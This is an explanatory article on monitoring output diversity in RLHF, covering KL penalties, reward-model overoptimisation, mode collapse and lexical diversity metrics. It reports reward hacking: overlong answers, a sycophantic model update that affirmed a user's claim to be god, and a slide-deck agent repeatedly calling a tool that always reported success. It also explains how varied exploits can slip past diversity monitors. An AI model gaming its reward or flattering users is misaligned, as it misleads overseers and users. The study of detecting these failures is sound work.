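# Monitoring Output Diversity During Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

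## What RLHF optimises, and the two failures to watch for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define, such as a helpful reply or a good summary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

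In the last step of RLHF, the model's answers can get worse or become more alike even while the training score keeps rising. Monitoring output diversity means drawing several answers from the model at intervals during training and measuring how much they differ. Teams do this to detect the loss of diversity itself, and in the hope that it gives early warning of a loss of quality. Testing whether it does requires defining the two failures separately.

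### From demonstrations to a trained policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to every whole response y to a prompt x. The *policy*, π(y|x), is the probability distribution over responses given by the model being trained.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model pretrained on a large body of text to imitate good answers to sample prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the *reference model*, π_ref.

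Next comes the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with posts from Reddit. They showed labellers two summaries of a post, asked which was better, and trained a model to give each summary a number r(x, y), so that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number r(x, y) is the *proxy reward*. It approximates human judgements, which are noisy. On a sample of comparisons in that project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73%.

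In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that score well. The usual objective is

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. For one prompt it is

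KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Subtracting β times this quantity is the *KL penalty*, and β sets its weight. Implementations often charge the penalty token by token, as log π minus log π_ref for each token of the sampled response, and add the reward model's score at the end; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out this version.

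Two runs with the same β can end up at quite different KL distances from the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) therefore adjusted β during some of their experiments, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update. A KL distance to a reference model is still the most popular restraint in RLHF, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

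Many recent training runs have no learned reward model. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs unit tests on code, and its result is a *verifiable reward*. Some of these runs also drop the KL penalty; *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites one that scaled up PPO on rule-based rewards without one. Such runs can show how optimising a reward narrows a policy, but not how a learned reward model fails once the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data.

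### Overoptimisation

The *gold reward* is the quality that the proxy reward is meant to measure, as careful human judges would rate it. Asking them to rate every checkpoint is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

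The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Training past that peak is called *overoptimisation*. Much of it comes from *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the proxy score through features that do not make the response better. Answer length is the standard example. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues saw policies in related experiments produce very long answers where a short one was preferable.

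Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its own task, whereas an overoptimised policy does get better at scoring well with the reward model. The problem is that the score is an imperfect measure of what the training is meant to improve.

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that under reinforcement learning it closely follows

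R(d) = d (α − β log d)

with α and β fitted to the data. This β is a fitting constant and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in the objective; the runs behind the main curves had a penalty weight of zero. The authors add that the formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The slope of R is α − β − β log d, so R peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at log d = 1.5, where d = 4.48 and the KL is about 20 nats. Gold reward falls back to zero, the level of the starting policy, at log d = α/β = 2.5, where d = 12.2 and the KL is about 148 nats.

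| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward R(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

This curve is fairly flat around its peak. The gold reward stays within a fifth of its maximum from 4 to 49 nats, so a team with noisy quality scores from a handful of checkpoints will not easily see where it starts to fall. The position of the peak also depends heavily on the constants, and lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to 106. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger while α hardly changes, so their formula predicts a peak at a much higher KL for a larger reward model. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be useless for another.

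In their test, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance, but no measurably higher gold reward. The penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. The test covered one size of policy and one size of reward model, and the authors warn that the result may depend heavily on hyperparameters. Lambert claims that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance, but cites no experiment, so the test is better evidence even though it covers only one set-up.

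Later work has mostly added to doubts about the KL penalty. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), gold reward kept rising under a KL penalty only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas a constraint based on the responses covered by the reward model's training data avoided overoptimisation at larger distances. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that KL regularisation does not cure heavy-tailed reward errors, in which extreme values are too common to ignore. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the underlying objection, which is that the penalty limits how far the policy can follow a faulty proxy but does not correct the proxy.

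A similar curve has been found with direct alignment methods, which skip the separate reward model and train the policy straight on preference pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied three such methods to Reddit summaries, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty weights. For gold reward they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell with KL, and some of the loosely constrained runs did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The formula from 2022 fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The results are therefore good evidence for a hump but rather weak evidence for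 the logarithm in the formula. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the three methods, showed little or no hump.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data moves the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which the policy picks among responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds roughly log M, increasing it further with the same data brings no more gain.

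They checked the data half of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward each proxy could deliver closely followed √log M, although plain log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. Under either form, gold reward rises very slowly with more data. They tested best-of-n sampling (draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward) and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training to future work. Their KL figures are unsuitable for configuring a PPO run, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, as Gao and colleagues showed.

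Fresh preference data also delays overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the researchers ran several rounds of training, each time retraining the reward model on all preference data so far and restarting the policy from the supervised model. Each round narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward, but later rounds narrowed it by less.

### Mode collapse, with and without overoptimisation

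*Mode collapse*, also called distributional collapse, occurs when the policy concentrates on a few kinds of response although other good ones exist. *SuperHF* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which a policy that maximises reward with no KL term puts all its probability on one optimal sequence. As the policy moves towards that limit, its *policy entropy*, the average unpredictability of its choices per token or per whole response, falls. The milder form that *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes is more typical. Responses grow repetitive, but their quality stays high.

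This definition does not require a faulty reward. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), collapse persists even under careful tuning because maximising expected reward itself causes it.

The words "although other good ones exist" matter because some narrowing is an improvement. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. Other choices should stay varied, such as the gender of characters in a model's stories.

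Stiennon and colleagues hoped that the KL term would prevent collapse as well as keep the policy where the reward model is valid. But a policy can lose nine-tenths of its range at a KL divergence that looks modest on a plot. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten kinds of good answer, and the policy drops nine of them but keeps all the variety of wording within the tenth. The KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment, and in the worked example above, gold reward is still rising at 2.3 nats.

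The two failures can occur separately or together. Published cases rarely include measurements of both, so some of the examples document only one.

The summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues comes closest to a healthy run. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Summaries from their larger policy still won about 65% of the time after controlling for length. Gold reward, as judged by people, therefore rose. These preferences do not measure whether the policy kept its range. To check that, one could sample, say, eight summaries of the same post and see whether they still differ about as much as the supervised model's.

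Overoptimisation without collapse looks like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which Lambert discusses as a case of extreme sycophancy. When a user told the model that they felt they were both god and a prophet, the model affirmed it. Training that overweights supportive answers can produce this behaviour. Lambert reports no measure of output diversity for the update, but a model can flatter users in many different ways, and a diversity monitor would then show nothing unusual.

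One measured case of collapse without overoptimisation comes from a deployed system rather than an RLHF run. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 across five evaluation windows while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5, so monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the collapse.

*Learning to Present* (2026) describes both failures occurring together in an agent trained to make slide decks with a set of tools. The reward was partly a programmed bonus for each successful step, not a learned model of human preferences. One tool, meant for reviewing the deck, returned success whatever state the deck was in, and each call earned 0.01. With no KL penalty, the policy ended up calling almost nothing but that tool, while the average reward rose from about −1 towards zero. At step 300, when the collapse was already under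 way, the researchers took the high variance of the rewards as a sign of healthy variety in behaviour.

### Why a monitor has to compare responses

Reward scores can fail to show that a policy has collapsed. Suppose a prompt has ten good responses, each of which scores 0.9, and one policy gives all ten with equal probability while another always gives the first. Every score is 0.9 under both policies, so the mean, variance, minimum and full histogram are identical. Even a perfect judge would miss the collapse if it read one response at a time, because it would correctly give each response full marks.

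A score depends on the text of one response, while collapse is a property of the distribution from which responses come. Scores can vary with response quality or prompt difficulty, so variation in scores doesn't show whether the content varies. The two policies differ in the chance that two responses to the prompt match, Σ π(y|x)², which is one in ten for the first policy and certainty for the second. Bajaj makes the same distinction between the failures on conceptual grounds, with reward hacking requiring a human preference evaluation from outside the training loop to detect, and mode collapse requiring a probe of the outputs as a distribution.

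One can estimate policy entropy by averaging −log π(y|x) over single responses, but this requires the policy's own probabilities, which a reader cannot get from the text alone. Entropy also does not separate variety in meaning from variety in wording, so ten wordings of one idea can have the same entropy as ten different ideas.

*Per-prompt diversity* is how much several responses to the same prompt differ, and *across-prompt diversity* is how much responses to different prompts differ. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment has lost some across-prompt diversity, even if the rest of each reply varies. Both can be measured as *lexical diversity*, the variety of words and phrases, or *semantic diversity*, the variety of meaning. Semantic diversity is usually measured as the distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers assigned so that texts with similar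 meanings are close together.

These comparisons cannot establish overoptimisation, because varied responses may all be bad. Establishing it requires a *held-out judge*, a human or model evaluator whose scores are not used in training. In an early example reproduced by Lambert, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised against one and tracked the scores from the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

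The quality of a judge of this kind depends on its data. Casper and colleagues note that overoptimisation is difficult to detect during training without labelled examples from the region that the policy is now exploring. Those labels cost money, whereas comparing a few sampled responses costs little, so diversity is an appealing alarm for both failures. For overoptimisation, the alarm's value depends on its *lead time*, the number of training steps between the alarm and the failure it warns of. If diversity falls only after quality does, the alarm comes too late and the lead time is negative.

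## Why optimising a reward narrows the outputs

The RLHF objective usually favours a narrow policy, so diversity usually falls in healthy runs as well as failing ones. Whether a fall is cause for concern therefore depends on what caused it. A KL penalty reduces the narrowing, but gradient updates can still narrow a policy more than the objective requires. A rare exploit in the reward can temporarily make the outputs more varied.

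### Reward without a penalty

For a single prompt, the expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), the average of the rewards of all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. This average reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on responses that share the highest reward. If one response scores 2.31 and the next best scores 2.30, the policy with the highest expected reward gives the first response every time. Because a learned reward model outputs real numbers, exact ties between different texts are rare, so the optimum usually puts all its probability on one response.

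With verifiable rewards, every correct answer scores 1, so ties are normal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a varied policy and a collapsed one can then have the same expected reward, so maximising it allows collapse but does not require it.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the penalty, and leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

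J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

To find its maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,  where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves

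J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimum. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards π*.

A large penalty weight β keeps π* close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates it on the responses with the highest reward. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β copied from another project may therefore have a different effect unless the two reward models use similar scales.

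### How small reward differences become large ones

For any two responses, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.1 the better one is e (about 2.7) times as likely under π*. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, it is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely. A reward model can easily be wrong by 0.1 when it compares two good answers, so with a weak penalty the optimum can consist almost entirely of whichever good answer the reward model overrates.

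When two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals one, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one correct answer nine times as often as another, so does π*. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. Calling it collapse seems an exaggeration, since the policy favours one correct answer over another no more than the reference model did. Their argument is strongest when rewards differ, as they usually do with a learned reward model.

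If the less likely response has the higher reward, β determines which one the policy makes more likely. In one simulation, two good outcomes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy gave more probability to the outcome with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and to the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

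GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse depends on the shape of the target distribution rather than the direction of the KL term. The direction is often blamed because minimising KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL, has a reputation for locking on to one peak of a distribution. In their account, this holds for a model too simple to fit several peaks, while a flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either direction. Swapping the direction of the penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but equally rewarded responses still keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference model.

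Their experiments on language models only partly fit this account. In one, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and a program gave a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the 1 that the model already favoured before training. The formula predicts only that the model keeps its original odds between 1 and 2, so unless those odds were already extreme, the optimum alone does not explain why the runs settled on one answer.

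Another of their experiments was closer to RLHF because it used a learned reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each sampled response with others to the same prompt, to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on prompts from real chat logs. Lexical diversity rose from 0.41 to 0.50, while semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, a drop of about two standard errors. A reward model not used in training rated the trained policy slightly higher than the original. The outputs narrowed far less than the formula gives at β = 0.001, probably because the run stopped well short of its optimum.

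### How gradient updates favour the leader

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* looks at the path that training takes instead of its end point. The analysis treats each final answer as an outcome i with its own adjustable score zᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where the *advantage* aᵢ is the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average. The balance between two outcomes therefore changes at the rate

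d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The expected update multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. If two answers are equally good, they have the same advantage, but the more frequent one gets the larger update and becomes more frequent still.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The optimum under a KL penalty keeps the ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities at 3 to 1 for every β. Under gradient ascent on the reward alone, by the equation above, the ratio rises to about 8 to 1 by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 24 to 1 at 99%. This narrowing could account for the runs that settled on a single number.

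The paper's equation doesn't fully support its claim that collapse is exponential and inevitable. The ratio grows exponentially only while the gap pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ stays constant. In this calculation the gap shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, so the collapse slows towards the end. The equation also describes expected reward without a KL penalty. Adding one changes the objective, and π* becomes the only resting point at which every outcome keeps some probability. The paper accepts that a penalty works against the collapse but argues that the penalty needs careful tuning.

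In the paper's simplest test, a program moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. After training with GRPO and an entropy bonus, it still put most of its probability on one region. Neither this test nor the softmax analysis uses a learned reward model, but the feedback between frequency and update size should also occur in RLHF because it does not depend on where the reward comes from. Its strength in a large language model is less certain, because different answers share parameters and an update to one also changes others.

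### Why every response can stay possible in a collapsed policy

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, and they argue in an appendix that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. Their proof uses the same formula for π*. An exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, π* does too, a property called *full support*. They conclude from this that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic policy.

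The proof is sound, but it shows only that no probability reaches exactly zero. They also note that π* concentrates near the best actions as the penalty weight approaches zero. Their experiments set both the KL and entropy weights to 0.01. With these two terms, the optimum multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward difference divided by the sum of the weights. If one error always fools the checker and another never does, their rewards differ by 1, and the odds shift towards the first by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The second error remains possible but would never appear in a sample in practice.

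An ordinary language model gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability both before and after training, so full support does not distinguish a varied policy from a collapsed one. A monitor that draws eight or even a thousand responses can reliably detect only the kinds of response that still have a reasonable share of the probability.

Dymetman gives a more useful defence of the KL penalty and shows where it fails. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, lowering β drives π* towards the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative odds of its correct answers unchanged, rather than towards a single answer. The KL divergence of that filtered model from the reference is −log A, where A is the reference model's chance of a correct answer. If A is 10%, that is 2.3 nats. A policy that has moved further than this from the reference on a prompt has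 also changed the relative odds among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, which the reward did not require.

A real policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman's example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct sequence 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot in general match the last token to the first. It can still produce correct sequences by repeating the same token. At β = 0.2, the optimised policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Its entropy eventually fell to 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

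Less narrowing was possible, since other policies of the same restricted kind came much closer to the filtered model, although they were right less often. Dymetman also reports that a policy able to represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed under gradient training when β was small. A run can therefore collapse despite full support and a varied optimum. With a learned reward, the optimum itself is likely to be narrow too.

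### Preference data that favour familiar text

Even a reward model that predicts its annotators perfectly can narrow the outputs if the annotators prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference *typicality bias* and argues that it plays a central part in mode collapse. The paper traces the bias to established findings in cognitive psychology and reports evidence of it in preference datasets. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to choose responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more preference data of the same kind will not remove this bias.

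The formula for π* shows how a slight taste for the familiar could grow. Suppose the reward contains a term α log π_ref(y), so that likelier text earns a little more. Then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r₀(y)/β )

where r₀ is the rest of the reward. With α = β = 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 2. Two equally good answers that stood at 4 to 1 in the reference model move to 16 to 1. Without the bias they would have stayed at 4 to 1. The effect grows as β shrinks, so a weaker penalty makes the same bias do more damage.

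Some preference for likely text is reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick improbable words more often, made text less coherent more than it made it novel. Comparing equally correct responses removes part of the legitimate reason for the preference, but an unusual correct answer may still be clumsier than a familiar one. The amount of bias in the measured preference therefore depends on what else the comparison held equal.

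The bias also makes a poor judge harder to recognise. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A held-out judge with that preference would favour the same narrowing that the reward model caused, so keeping its scores out of training does not make its preferences independent of the reward model's.

### A rare exploit can raise diversity

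Unlike in the cases so far, stronger optimisation can broaden the outputs for a time if the reward has an exploit. For example, suppose four types of response have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The proxy reward is 1 for each of the first three and 2 for the last, an exploit that the reward model overrates.

Under π*, the exploit's weight is 0.1 · exp(2/β), and the other three together weigh 0.9 · exp(1/β). Dividing both by exp(1/β) gives the exploit's share:

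s = 0.1 · exp(1/β) / ( 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(1/β) )

At β = 1 this is 0.272/1.172, or 0.23. The probabilities of the other three types stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 and fall to 0.34, 0.26 and 0.17. The entropy of the four types, −Σ π log π, rises from 1.28 to 1.36 nats because the probabilities are now closer to equal.

The table shows how the optimum changes as the penalty weakens. For the quality column, we assume that the exploit is worth 0 and each of the other types is worth 1.

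| β | Exploit's share | Average proxy reward | Average quality | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two responses match in type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Entropy returns to its starting level only when the exploit makes up about 44% of responses. By then average quality has dropped from 0.90 to 0.56, but a chart of entropy would show no problem. Comparing pairs of responses does not help, because the chance that two responses match returns to its starting value at almost the same point, when the exploit makes up 43%. At β = 0.2 the collapse is obvious, but hardly any good responses are left.

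An exploit that was common from the start, by contrast, reduces diversity as soon as it begins to spread. If the exploit has a reference probability of 0.4 and the three good types have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the starting entropy is again 1.28 nats. At β = 1, the exploit's share is already 64% and entropy has fallen to 1.01 nats. At β = 0.2, its share is 99% and entropy is 0.07 nats.

The share at which an exploit starts to lower entropy depends on how varied the other responses are. If H is the entropy of the good types alone, total entropy rises with the exploit's share until that share reaches 1/(1 + exp(H)), which is 26% in the original example. With a thousand equally likely good types, the threshold would be about 0.1%, so a single stock phrase that exploits the reward would lower entropy almost at once. But if the exploit is flattery that comes in as many forms as all the other responses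 put together, entropy keeps rising until flattery makes up half the output. Exploits that are rare at first and take many forms can therefore go undetected by a diversity monitor for the longest.

### What this implies about the order of events

The table compares optima at different penalty weights, while a monitor follows one run over time, but in this example the two look similar. Gradient ascent on the proxy reward with no penalty first raises entropy to about 1.37 nats. Entropy then falls, returning to its starting level when the exploit has about 45% of the probability. An alarm that goes off when entropy drops below its starting level would have a negative lead time, because quality falls from the first update.

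When outputs converge on a common exploit, diversity and quality fall together. If the reward model prefers one good answer to others that are just as good, diversity falls but quality doesn't change. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether diversity or quality will fall first. It implies that a stable or rising diversity score is weak evidence against reward hacking, particularly early in a run.

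Quality never improves in the example, but gold reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues rose before it fell. Gold reward can rise only if there are poor responses for training to remove, and removing them can also narrow the policy. A real run may lose diversity while quality improves, regain some as an exploit spreads, and lose it again once the exploit dominates. Whether this happens depends on how often the reference model already produces exploits, how varied those exploits are, and how close the run gets to its optimum before it stops. The formulas do not give these quantities or convert them into training steps, so lead times have to be measured in experiments.

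## Measuring diversity from sampled responses

A diversity metric turns a set of responses into one number. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the same metrics for per-prompt and across-prompt diversity. They drew K = 16 responses to each of N = 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 separately and averaged the 500 scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took one response to each prompt and scored those 500 responses as a single set. With D as the metric and Oᵢ as the set of responses to prompt i, whose first member is Oᵢ[1],

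per-prompt diversity = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ)

across-prompt diversity = D( O₁[1], O₂[1], …, O_N[1] )

The choice of D can change the conclusion. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model with its post-trained versions and found that lexical diversity held steady or rose while semantic diversity fell. The reinforcement learning in that study used verifiable rewards, but the metrics are computed only from the response text, so they can disagree in the same way under a learned reward.

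### Counting shared words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The most widely used lexical metric is the share of n-grams in the set that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Suppose someone asks a model how to sleep better, and four samples give these answers:

1. Drink less coffee in the evening.
2. Avoid any caffeine late at night.
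3. Drink warm milk in the evening.
4. Take a walk in the evening.

The set of answers has 24 words, 17 of them different, so distinct-1 is 17/24, or 0.71. It has 20 two-word phrases, 16 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.80. Answers 1 and 2 give almost the same advice but have no words in common, so as a pair they get a distinct-1 of 1, the highest possible score. Answers 1 and 3 recommend different things but get 0.67. The paraphrases therefore get a higher distinct-n score than the pair with different recommendations.

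Self-BLEU compares responses two at a time. BLEU is a score for machine translation. For two texts of equal length, it is the geometric mean of the shares of words, two-word phrases and so on in one text that also occur in the other. When the lengths differ, a penalty applies to texts that are too short. Then

self-BLEU = average of BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ) over pairs of responses

and a high value means low diversity. Answers 1 and 3 share four of six words and two of five two-word phrases, so their BLEU is √(4/6 × 2/5), or 0.52. The average over all six pairs is 0.24. Standard BLEU counts phrases of up to four words and, unless the software smooths zero counts, gives a zero to any two texts with no four-word phrase in common. That would be every pair here, so the standard version is a poor choice for very short responses. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of responses. Sixteen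 responses make only 120 pairs, but an across-prompt set of 500 makes about 125,000.

METEOR, another translation score, also matches words that share a stem or appear in a list of synonyms. If P and R are the shares of words matched in the two texts, m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form, its original version is

METEOR = [ 10PR / (R + 9P) ] · [ 1 − 0.5 (c/m)³ ]

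For answers 1 and 3, P and R are both 4/6, and the four matches form two runs, which gives a score of 0.63. Answers 1 and 2 still score zero, because coffee and caffeine are related words but not synonyms. *SuperHF* averaged METEOR over pairs of responses from the same test dataset, not the same prompt, so its "METEOR similarity" measures across-prompt diversity. It is therefore suitable for catching stock phrases, such as the irrelevant platitudes that some of the paper's models added to every answer. The paper treats a rise in this score as a sign of reward hacking, but the score measures only how similar the responses are.

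Now replace answer 2 with "Keep your bedroom dark and quiet", so that the set contains four different pieces of advice.

| Metric | Answer 2 is a paraphrase | Answer 2 is new advice |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-BLEU (up to two-word phrases) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| METEOR similarity | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Distinct answers, grouped by meaning | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

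The lexical scores stay the same because the new answer shares no more words with the others than the old one did. A model that gave the same advice in four wordings with no overlap would even get a perfect distinct-n score.

Lexical metrics can also give nonsense high scores. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that people do not consider a sentence more diverse because someone has shuffled its words or added meaningless ones. Both changes can still create new n-grams, so a policy that breaks down into gibberish may show rising lexical diversity. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) lists metrics of sentence structure that count part-of-speech patterns, which could expose a policy that changes its vocabulary but reuses one sentence pattern.

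### Why longer responses look less diverse

Distinct-n falls as text gets longer, even if the writer's vocabulary and habits stay the same, because every extra word adds to the total but only new words add to the number of different words. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) reports that psycholinguists ran into this problem decades ago when they used the same ratio to study children's speech. RLHF often makes responses longer, so a fall in distinct-n may reflect only the added length.

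Liu and colleagues proposed *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD) as a correction. With N different tokens among C in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens,

EAD = N / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )

The divisor is the expected number of different tokens in C uniform random draws from a vocabulary of V tokens. A given token is never drawn with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C, so it appears at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C. Multiplying this by V gives the expected number.

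A few common words make up much of real text, so words are far from equally likely to appear. Liu and colleagues assumed that the expected number of distinct tokens in real text would rise in proportion to the number expected if all tokens were equally likely. This held well enough on film subtitles, where EAD stayed roughly level as sentences got longer. On Twitter, EAD still fell with length. They suggest this is probably because a limit on post length makes people pack more into fewer words.

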